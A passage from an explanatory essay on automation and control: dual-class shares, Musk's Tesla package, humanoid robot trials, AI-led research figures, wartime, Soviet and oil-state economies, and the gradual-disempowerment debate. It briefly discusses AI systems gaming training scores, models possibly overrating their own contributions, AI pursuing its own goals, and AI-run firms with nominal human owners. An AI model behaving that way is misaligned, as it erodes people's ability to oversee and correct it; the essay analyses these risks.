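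Traditional pension funds separate people from ownership even further. Members are promised a fixed pension, so if the fund's investments in robot makers do well, the gain mostly lets the employer contribute less. Members are safer than shareholders if the investments do badly, but they have no vote and miss the extra income that Freeman hopes would make up for lost wages.

#### Founders with extra votes

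Some founders have the opposite arrangement, with much more control than their share of the income would suggest. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, mostly in a class of shares that carry ten votes each. If a founder owns a fraction s of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder's part of the vote is

10s / (10s + 1 − s)

With s at 13%, this comes to about 60%, close to Zuckerberg's actual share of the votes. A founder needs only one-eleventh of the shares, about 9.1%, to reach half the votes. Most of Meta's other shareholders have repeatedly supported proposals to give every share one vote, but the proposals have failed each time.

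If Meta paid out $10 billion instead of spending it on chips, Zuckerberg would get about $1.3 billion and the other shareholders would get $8.7 billion. Zuckerberg can make that choice even though the others together have much more at stake. If they dislike his decision, they can sell their shares, which may lower the price and embarrass the company, but the buyers will have just as little say.

People who own no shares in a company can also have some control over it. German law gives employees' representatives half the seats on the supervisory boards of the largest companies, although a chair chosen by the shareholders can break a tie. A German car worker may therefore have more influence over whether a factory buys robots than an American who owns a few thousand dollars of stock in the company that makes the robots.

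### Elon Musk and the "robot army"

Tesla has only one class of voting shares, so Elon Musk, its chief executive, could not get extra votes the way Zuckerberg did. In September 2025 Tesla's board proposed a pay package that would give Musk about 424 million more shares, roughly 12% of the company, in twelve parts. To receive all of them, Musk must raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion and meet a series of profit and product targets, including delivering a million robots. The full award would be worth around $1 trillion and, with his existing shares, would bring his stake to roughly a quarter of the company or more.

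Musk told investors in October that if Tesla built a "robot army", he wanted a "strong influence" over it, though not outright control. He said the money was not the point. He did not want to build the robots and then lose his job because advisory firms had told shareholders to vote against him. He also said shareholders should still be able to dismiss him if he went insane.

Two of those firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, recommended rejecting the package, and Norway's public wealth fund voted against it. Shareholders approved it in November 2025 with more than 75% of the votes. Musk could vote his own shares, about 15% of the total, so support among other shareholders was somewhat lower, but they still backed the package by a wide margin.

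Musk said unusually plainly that he wanted shares for influence, one of the motives Trammell suggested for accumulating without limit. He is only one person, and someone negotiating a trillion-dollar award has good reason to say the money does not matter. But the vote shows that other shareholders will grant control to someone they expect to make them richer.

A 25% stake would give Musk a great deal of influence without a majority. Suppose the owners of four-fifths of the remaining shares vote. They hold 60% of the company, so with Musk's stake, 85% of the shares are voted, and half of that is 42.5%. Musk would need only 17.5% more to reach it, or about 29% of the other votes.

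How much that matters for control of the robots depends on what happens after Tesla sells them. A warehouse that buys a robot can tell it which boxes to move. But Tesla already changes how its cars drive through software updates, and a robot maker could do the same to machines it no longer owned. Whoever ran the company would then have some control over a million robots in other people's buildings, no matter how many of the company's shares those people held.

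### From a car order to a robot's hand

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024. Most are arms bolted in place that make movements an engineer has programmed in advance.

Humanoid robots that run on AI models control more of their own actions. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model and described a trial at Mercedes-Benz in which a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on production lines. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

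In a typical car factory, the process starts when a customer orders a car with, say, grey seats and a tow bar. Scheduling software gives the car a place in the production sequence and lists the parts it needs. Someone collects those parts and takes them to the line in time for assembly. In a factory that uses humanoids for this job, different people and systems would settle each step:

| Decision | Who makes it |
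|---|---|
| Which seats and extras the car has | the customer, from the options on offer |
| Which models and options to offer | the carmaker's managers |
| Whether a robot or a person collects the parts | the carmaker's managers, often after talks with employees |
| Which part to fetch next | scheduling software, following rules that managers approved |
| What the robot must never do | the carmaker, the robot's maker and the AI developer, within safety law |
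| How to reach for and grip the part | the AI model |

When a customer orders grey seats, a robot fetches grey seats, so the customer's preference determines what the robot handles, as the purpose claim would predict. But the customer has no say over whether a robot does the work, and probably never finds out. The AI model determines much of how the robot moves but has almost no influence on what the factory is for.

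At a 96% success rate, a robot that picks 1,000 parts a shift would still fail 40 times, and a person or another machine would have to notice and fix each mistake. Mercedes-Benz and Google DeepMind ran the test as a proof of concept, so it is weak evidence about how factories will use such robots once they are reliable.

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 on a longer trial at BMW's South Carolina factory. Its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, at one kind of workstation. BMW had chosen the task, the parts and the required speed, and Figure counted how often a person had to step in as one of its measures of success.

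### Who leads the work on software

AI has taken over more decisions in software, where it does not need a body. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. Google DeepMind said in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

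Google DeepMind's 88% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so they don't show that AI acts alone on 12% of code changes at Google DeepMind and 26% of the work at Anthropic. An AI system can lead a project and still need a person's help with most of the code, and a code change that needs no help may be a repair too small to count as leading anything. The companies may also classify human involvement differently, so an engineer's quick approval might count as steering at one and as supervision at the other.

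The 26% is also uncertain because Anthropic used its own models as judges. If Claude tends to overrate Claude's contribution, the figure is too high. That bias is less likely to explain the rise since February, unless the judging also changed.

Both figures count work, which is a poor way to find out who is in charge. Suppose an AI system makes 999 small improvements to a program without help, and then a manager decides to sell the program to the army. The AI took 99.9% of the actions, but the manager made the choice that matters most to everybody else.

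The opposite error is also possible, because a person may formally approve every change without understanding any of them. If engineers accept whatever an AI system proposes because they have no time to check it, a company could truthfully report that a human took part in all its decisions even though the system made most of them.

Better measures would record who chose each project, who could stop the work, how often supervisors rejected the AI's proposals, and whether they had the time and knowledge to do so. Executives at both companies still decide which models to train and how much computing power to use on them. The 26% and the 88% would stay the same if a single executive made all those decisions.

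## Historical comparisons with economies that depended less on consumers or workers

No economy has ever run without workers, but some governments have directed production for years with little regard for what shoppers wanted, and others have relied on oil revenue and needed little of what most citizens could produce. These cases are the closest thing to a test of how people's influence changes when those who direct production need them less.

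### American factories in wartime

American carmakers sold about 3.8 million passenger cars in 1941 and 139 in 1943. The federal government had stopped civilian car production in February 1942 because it wanted the steel, rubber and assembly lines for the war. Ford built more than 8,000 bombers at Willow Run in Michigan. Customers still had money to spend. Unemployment fell from nearly 10% in 1941 to just over 1% in 1944, and households saved about a quarter of their income after tax, partly because the shops had so little to sell.

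US consumption fell from about 63% of GDP in 1941 to about 48% in 1944, while total output grew very fast. Official figures suggest that people still consumed slightly more than before the war. The economic historian Robert Higgs disputes this, arguing that price controls hid shortages and falling quality. Either way, the government replaced millions of car buyers as the factories' customer and the factories were busier than ever, which weakens the sales claim.

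The public kept some power because the government needed people for almost everything else. About 12 million were in the armed forces by 1945. The number of income tax payers rose from about 4 million in 1939 to about 43 million in 1945, and about 85 million people bought war bonds. When roughly half a million coal miners went on strike in 1943, President Roosevelt seized the mines and Congress passed a law to restrict wartime strikes, but the miners still won more pay. Elections went ahead in 1942 and 1944. After the war, people spent their savings on the cars they had waited for, and carmakers sold 2.1 million in 1946 and more than 5 million in 1949.

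The American war economy shows that a government can override consumers' choices for years without harming production. It is poor evidence that a government with no need for workers, soldiers or taxpayers would hand control back afterwards. Most Americans supported the war, so the bombers were arguably what they wanted, though they expressed that preference through elections rather than purchases.

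### Soviet planners

Soviet leaders overrode consumers for much longer, and no election could remove them. The economist Abram Bergson estimated that household consumption fell from about 80% of output in 1928, when the first five-year plan began, to about 53% in 1937. According to official figures, producer goods such as steel and machinery rose from about 40% of industrial output in 1928 to 61% in 1940 and roughly three-quarters in the 1980s. Tugan-Baranovsky had imagined capitalists using coal and iron to make more coal and iron, and the Soviet government came closer to this than any capitalist had.

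In 1932 the Soviet government exported about 1.7 million tonnes of grain, largely to pay for foreign machinery, as a famine began that killed at least five million people. Industry kept growing even though the people who starved urgently needed food, because they had neither the money nor the votes to make the economy supply it.

In later decades, Soviet citizens had money but often could not buy what they wanted. Savings bank deposits rose from about 47 billion roubles in 1970 to about 221 billion in 1985, though economists disagree about how much of this money people would have spent if the shops had been better stocked. When more people wanted good shoes, the official price stayed the same and the queue got longer. Kantorovich's shadow prices could have helped the planners meet their targets with fewer resources, but would not have made them set targets that matched what shoppers wanted.

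The planners often failed to get what they wanted, too. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because their targets were in tonnes. Developers face the same problem when they train an AI system with a score, because the system can raise its score without doing what they wanted.

Soviet workers had one hold over the leadership, which needed their labor. In June 1962 the government raised the prices of meat and butter by up to 30%, and workers at a locomotive factory in Novocherkassk went on strike. Troops killed 26 people. The leadership then left the state price of meat unchanged until 1991, and spent heavily on subsidies and imported grain to keep food affordable.

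Planners in an automated economy could know far more about what shoppers want than earlier planners did, so if they ignored shoppers, it would be by choice. There would also be no workers who could stop a locomotive factory by walking out.

### Whether oil makes rulers less accountable

An oil state is a closer comparison in one respect, because its government can fund itself without most citizens' work. Political scientists call this a rentier state, where a rent is income from owning something scarce, beyond the cost of producing it. A government that lives on rents can leave people untaxed, which gives them less reason to demand a say. It can also afford generous favours and a large police force.

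The political scientist Michael Ross tested this idea in a 2001 study that Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, call a landmark. He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring how democratic each was from 0 to 10. After accounting for income, religion, earlier scores and other factors, he estimated that relying on oil exports as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points.

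The estimated damage was much smaller in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people, a discovery worth $10 billion a year led to an estimated drop of 0.93 points if the average income was $800, and 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

#### Why another study found nothing

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, instead found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. They compared each country mainly with its own past, using data that go back to 1800 for some measures, because comparisons between countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, so comparing it with Denmark risks wrongly blaming oil for its lack of democracy. Ross had already found that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he gave each country its own baseline.

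In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) replied to Haber and Menaldo using their own data. They pointed out that countries produced almost no oil for most of the two centuries. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year. Only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a few large Western companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Then those countries' governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and the money began to reach their rulers.

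The difference between countries with and without oil appears only after that change. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil became democracies more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers, the other dictatorships were five times as likely to become democracies.

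They also objected to how Haber and Menaldo had interpreted the histories of 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Most had become more democratic over time, which seemed to show that oil had not held them back. But if oil states rise from 3 to 4 on the ten-point democracy scale while similar countries without oil rise from 3 to 7, a researcher who looks only at the oil states will see progress and miss that they gained three points less than the others.

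Smith and Waldner accept part of each side's case. They find that oil producers in Latin America became democratic after the early 1980s, while those in the Middle East stayed autocratic and those in Africa and Southeast Asia had mixed outcomes. They argue that any oil curse is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They also suspect that oil helped some new democracies survive.

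The safest reading is that oil money has helped some dictatorships last longer, above all in the Gulf, and has seldom destroyed an established democracy. The argument about dates may matter most for AI, because oil seems to have protected rulers only once they, rather than foreign companies, received the money. AI revenue now goes mainly to companies, so the evidence from oil states applies directly only if governments come to depend on that revenue. If companies keep the money, they might gain political power of their own, which these studies did not measure.

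### Income and control in oil states

Even where oil pays for nearly everything, citizens' shares of the money and of the decisions vary enormously.

Norway saves its oil income in a public fund. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), put the fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Under a guideline that parliament supports, the government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, or about $9,000 per person. Norwegians receive this as public services rather than cash. They also have some control, since they elect the parliament that oversees the fund, and the fund votes its shares on behalf of all Norwegians, including those who own no shares themselves. For example, it voted against Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, but was outvoted.

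Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and a free press when it found oil. About 30% of the state's revenue comes from oil, so the government still depends on other taxes, many of them on work and spending. Its success therefore doesn't show what a democracy would do if its citizens' work became worthless.

Voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, too little to live on in either year. Residents cannot sell their stake or vote on how the fund invests. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the payment depends on the legislature's annual budget. But Alaskans can vote out politicians who cut the dividend, and in a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of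 voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government.

The Gulf monarchies provide public jobs, cheap energy and free health care, and most charge no income tax. In 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of new spending. Citizens get a good deal of income from these policies but very little control. Kuwait shared the most power, through an elected parliament that could question ministers, until the emir suspended it in 2024.

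Living under an autocrat who has oil doesn't guarantee an income either. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the rate was still 109, and the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that autocrats build welfare states when they fear a revolt.

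| | What citizens receive | What citizens control |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | public services worth about $9,000 a year each | the fund, through parliament |
| Alaska | a cheque, $1,000 in 2025 | the legislature that sets the cheque, but not their own stake |
| Gulf monarchies | jobs, services and subsidies | very little |
| Equatorial Guinea | almost nothing | almost nothing |

In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners. They do most of the work in private businesses but have no vote and few of the citizens' benefits. Gulf citizens come closer than anyone else to living off production they take little part in. They receive their share because the ruler recognises them as members of the nation, regardless of what they produce. The same principle could support everyone in an automated economy, or only a small group if membership were as restricted as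 it is in Qatar.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, take the oil states as one example of a more general danger. By gradual disempowerment they mean that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover. Their argument about the economy has roughly six steps:

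1. Today's economy serves people fairly well because people do most of the work and most of the buying.
2. AI systems work without rest, and companies can copy them cheaply. A company that insists on human workers and close human supervision loses business to rivals that do not.
3. Companies and students foresee this and invest less in human skills, which makes machines still more attractive.
4. People lose their wages and, unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, most of their purchasing power. Strikes and boycotts stop working too.
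5. AI systems take over decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers, and some may come to own assets. A growing share of production then follows goals other than people's.
6. Governments that live on taxes from AI companies, and use AI for policing and administration, have less reason to protect citizens from any of this.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, such as voting or choosing what to buy, from the implicit influence people have because others need them. The Soviet leadership kept meat cheap because of workers' implicit influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people underrate this influence because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. The cases above partly support their view. Governments in wartime America and the Soviet Union both made concessions to workers they could not replace, but Norway's parliament shared the oil money for reasons other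 than needing workers to pump the oil.

In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or benefits but direct a shrinking share of a huge economy. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

Government payments could prevent poverty, but they would give the state economic leverage over the people who are supposed to control it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people would then have to keep the government, rather than the economy, aligned with what they want.

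### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine rely more heavily on the comparison with oil. They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because it pays, or because people could otherwise remove or threaten those in charge. A school is a good investment for a state that will later tax the engineers it educates, but it is only a cost if AI does the engineering. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

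Drago and Laine also use this argument against the hope that people will always want human teachers. They grant that parents may well want them, but say nobody with money will have a reason to fund the schools. This goes too far, because parents who own capital could pay, and voters could make a government pay, as they do today for the care of people who will never work again. The argument works where parents have no capital and their votes don't influence the government.

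One proposed warning sign is the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 75% in Saudi Arabia. But oil also provides 30% in Norway, where people are doing well. The share indicates how little a government needs its people's taxes, but it doesn't measure how the government treats them.

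Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Even Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop its people's skills, because oil runs out, while AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs people to drill, keep the accounts and guard the palace, and AI could eventually do all of these jobs. A ruler with automated surveillance and drones would also have less to fear from a revolt, and that fear seems to have made Oman generous.

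The comparison is weaker in other respects. An oil field lies in one country, and whoever controls it collects the rent. Several companies can sell similar AI models, so competition could push prices down until most of the benefit goes to customers, or to the owners of scarce land, chips and electricity. Companies can also build their next data centre in a country with lower taxes, whereas an oil field can't be moved, so governments might capture less of the money than oil states do. Oil states also sell to foreigners who use the fuel to heat homes and drive to work. If every country automated, there would be no wage earners abroad to sell to.

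The history of oil also offers some hope for established democracies. *The Intelligence Curse* cites Masi and Ricciuti's finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies escaped the damage. Drago and Laine conclude that a democracy probably has to be in place before the curse begins. However, all of those democracies still needed their citizens' work.

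### Whether power would go to machines or to a few people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, disputes the fifth step, in which AI systems take over decisions and may come to own assets. It argues that when wages disappear, all income becomes capital income, and by default people own the capital. Owners can stay competitive without checking every decision an AI system makes. They can let it make as much money as possible and keep the money.

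Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among them might hold their pay close to the cost of running them, because it is so easy to make more of them. Governments could also tax whatever they earned above that. If AI systems received 80% of all income and people 20%, a 50% tax on the AI systems' share, paid out to people, would raise the human share to 60%.

According to the notes, most people could lose their influence, because only some people own much capital and governments would have less reason to care about the rest. But the notes contain no convincing account of how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would lose theirs, provided AI systems do as they are told. These leaders could ask a truthful AI adviser where events were heading, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The notes estimate that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-behaved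 AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want.

This is a strong reply to the claim that machines would displace every human owner, but it does very little for the ninety people without capital in the hypothetical economy of one hundred people. A tax helps them only if someone who still has power decides to levy it and share the proceeds.

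The notes also include an attempt at the best case for the other side, which turned out to be more convincing than expected. Suppose about 20 leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs of countries, and the most profitable systems are the ones that sometimes pursue their own goals. People who use these systems grow richer and come to believe that this behavior is fine. Those who object deploy less AI and so own less and less of the economy. The human share of the economy shrinks without anyone seizing anything.

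### People as a cost

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered the point about ownership in an interview with 80,000 Hours in January 2026. He agreed that income might flow to human owners at first but doubted that this would last. He said governments and companies bent on growth would see people as "meddlesome parasites" who produce nothing and still claim a large part of the output. People would also depend on machines, or on governments that no longer needed them, to enforce their property rights.

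His historical example is the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had political connections when the Industrial Revolution began, yet ended up with little of the new wealth. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the aristocrats mostly owned farmland, which lost value when cheap American grain arrived in the 1870s. Those who had coal under their fields or owned railway shares often did very well, and people with shares in AI companies would likewise own part of what was growing. The aristocracy also lost out partly because other people gained the vote and taxed inheritances, so its decline is some evidence that political power matters more than property.

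Duvenaud expects a comfortable period first, with cheap goods and little pressure on anyone. The danger comes later, when a growing machine economy runs short of something people also need, such as land. Taxes could then displace landowners without confiscation. Many governments already tax land, partly to encourage owners to make way for more productive uses.

Suppose a family earns $100,000 a year and pays a 1% yearly tax on land worth $100,000, which takes 1% of its income. Machines then bid the price of the land up to $10 million, while the family's income triples. The tax is now $100,000, a third of the family's income. The family is much richer but can barely afford to keep the land, and selling it would mean leaving its only home.

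Duvenaud's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the Earth holds a tiny share of the resources in space, so machines would give up very little by leaving it to people. Duvenaud replied that someone would have to be able to make that promise for everybody. A city with one government can protect the forest beside it, but if each household decides for itself, the one next to the trees will want to extend its garden into them. He concluded that any lasting good outcome requires strong global coordination, which he also finds frightening because a mistake could become permanent.

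He acknowledged gaps in this story and said it was plausible that people would go on collecting a small rent forever. He has shown that property alone would be a fragile protection, but not that the owners would fail to defend their property, particularly if they also controlled the police and the army.

### What each remedy would restore

The proposed remedies restore different things, as the invented economy of a hundred people shows. After full automation, ten owners receive all 2,000 of income and the other ninety people receive nothing. The table is based on the assumptions that each person's share of company votes matches their share of ownership and that everyone spends what they receive.

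| | Income of each of the ninety | Spending they direct | Company votes they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 30% tax, paid to them in cash | 6.7 | 30% | 0% |
| 30% of shares, without votes | 6.7 | 30% | 0% |
| 30% of shares, with votes | 6.7 | 30% | 30% |
| Ban on ownership by machines | 0 | 0% | 0% |

#### Cash

With cash payments, people can buy things again. In this example, the ninety end up with slightly more than the 6 each they once earned in wages, so producers have a reason to make what the ninety want. But the ninety have no say over how much of the economy's output goes into new factories or what those factories are for. The payments also work only if sellers respond to money, as the Soviet savers' experience shows.

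Governments can introduce cash payments quickly, but they can also cut them quickly, as Alaska did with its dividend in 2016. Duvenaud thinks that people with no other income would become full-time activists, with each group campaigning for a larger payment, and that governments might see them as a threat to stability. Alaska's politics already revolve partly around the dividend, although most Alaskans live on other income.

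#### Shares with votes

Shares with votes restore their owners' say over investment, but owners with a 30% stake can still lose every vote. With just over half of the votes, the ninety could make the companies pay out profits instead of building more data centres, or build something different. Owning most of the shares doesn't guarantee a majority of the votes, because some shares can carry ten times as many votes as others, as the founders' shares at Meta and Alphabet do.

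People also have to keep the shares. Between 1992 and 1994, the Russian government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation was high and many people were desperate for money, so they often sold their vouchers for less than $20. Factory managers and a few financiers ended up with most of the control. Imas proposes a fund whose stakes nobody can sell, which would avoid this. Its members would still need a way to decide how the fund votes. Officials supervised by parliament decide this for Norway's fund, and trustees appointed by the governor decide it for Alaska's.

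Shareholders may also find their votes hard to use. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which a company's board overrules its AI system's strategy and the share price collapses, because the system's plan was better for profits. Shareholders could still vote to give up some profit for other goals, and a public fund might do so. But they would have to understand the choice, and they would lose money if competitors did not do the same.

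#### Legal limits on ownership

A law that reserves property for humans, which Korinek also suggested, would keep income from going to machines. It would not help the ninety, because the owners are already human. It would be useful in the longer run because it would stop AI systems from building up their own wealth and keep the owners within reach of human taxes and courts.

Kulveit and colleagues propose restrictions on AI ownership, among other measures, but expect such restrictions to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit reduces companies' profits, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that enforced it alone could fall behind countries that did not.

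Medieval England tried something similar to limit the Church's landholding. The Church never died or left heirs, and it seldom sold land, so estates it acquired rarely changed hands again, and lords lost the payments due to them when a landholder died. In 1279 Edward I banned transfers of land to the Church without permission, but kings sold exemptions. Donors also got around the ban by giving land to trustees who held it for the Church's benefit, a loophole Parliament didn't close until 1391.

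The same trick would work with AI. A person could own a company on paper, collect a small fee and never overrule the AI system that runs it. Every asset would then have a human owner, as the law required, but the system would decide what to do with nearly all the profits. To prevent that, a law would have to protect control rights as well as titles. For example, it could require that owners can withdraw the profits and replace the system, and that someone periodically checks that they still can.
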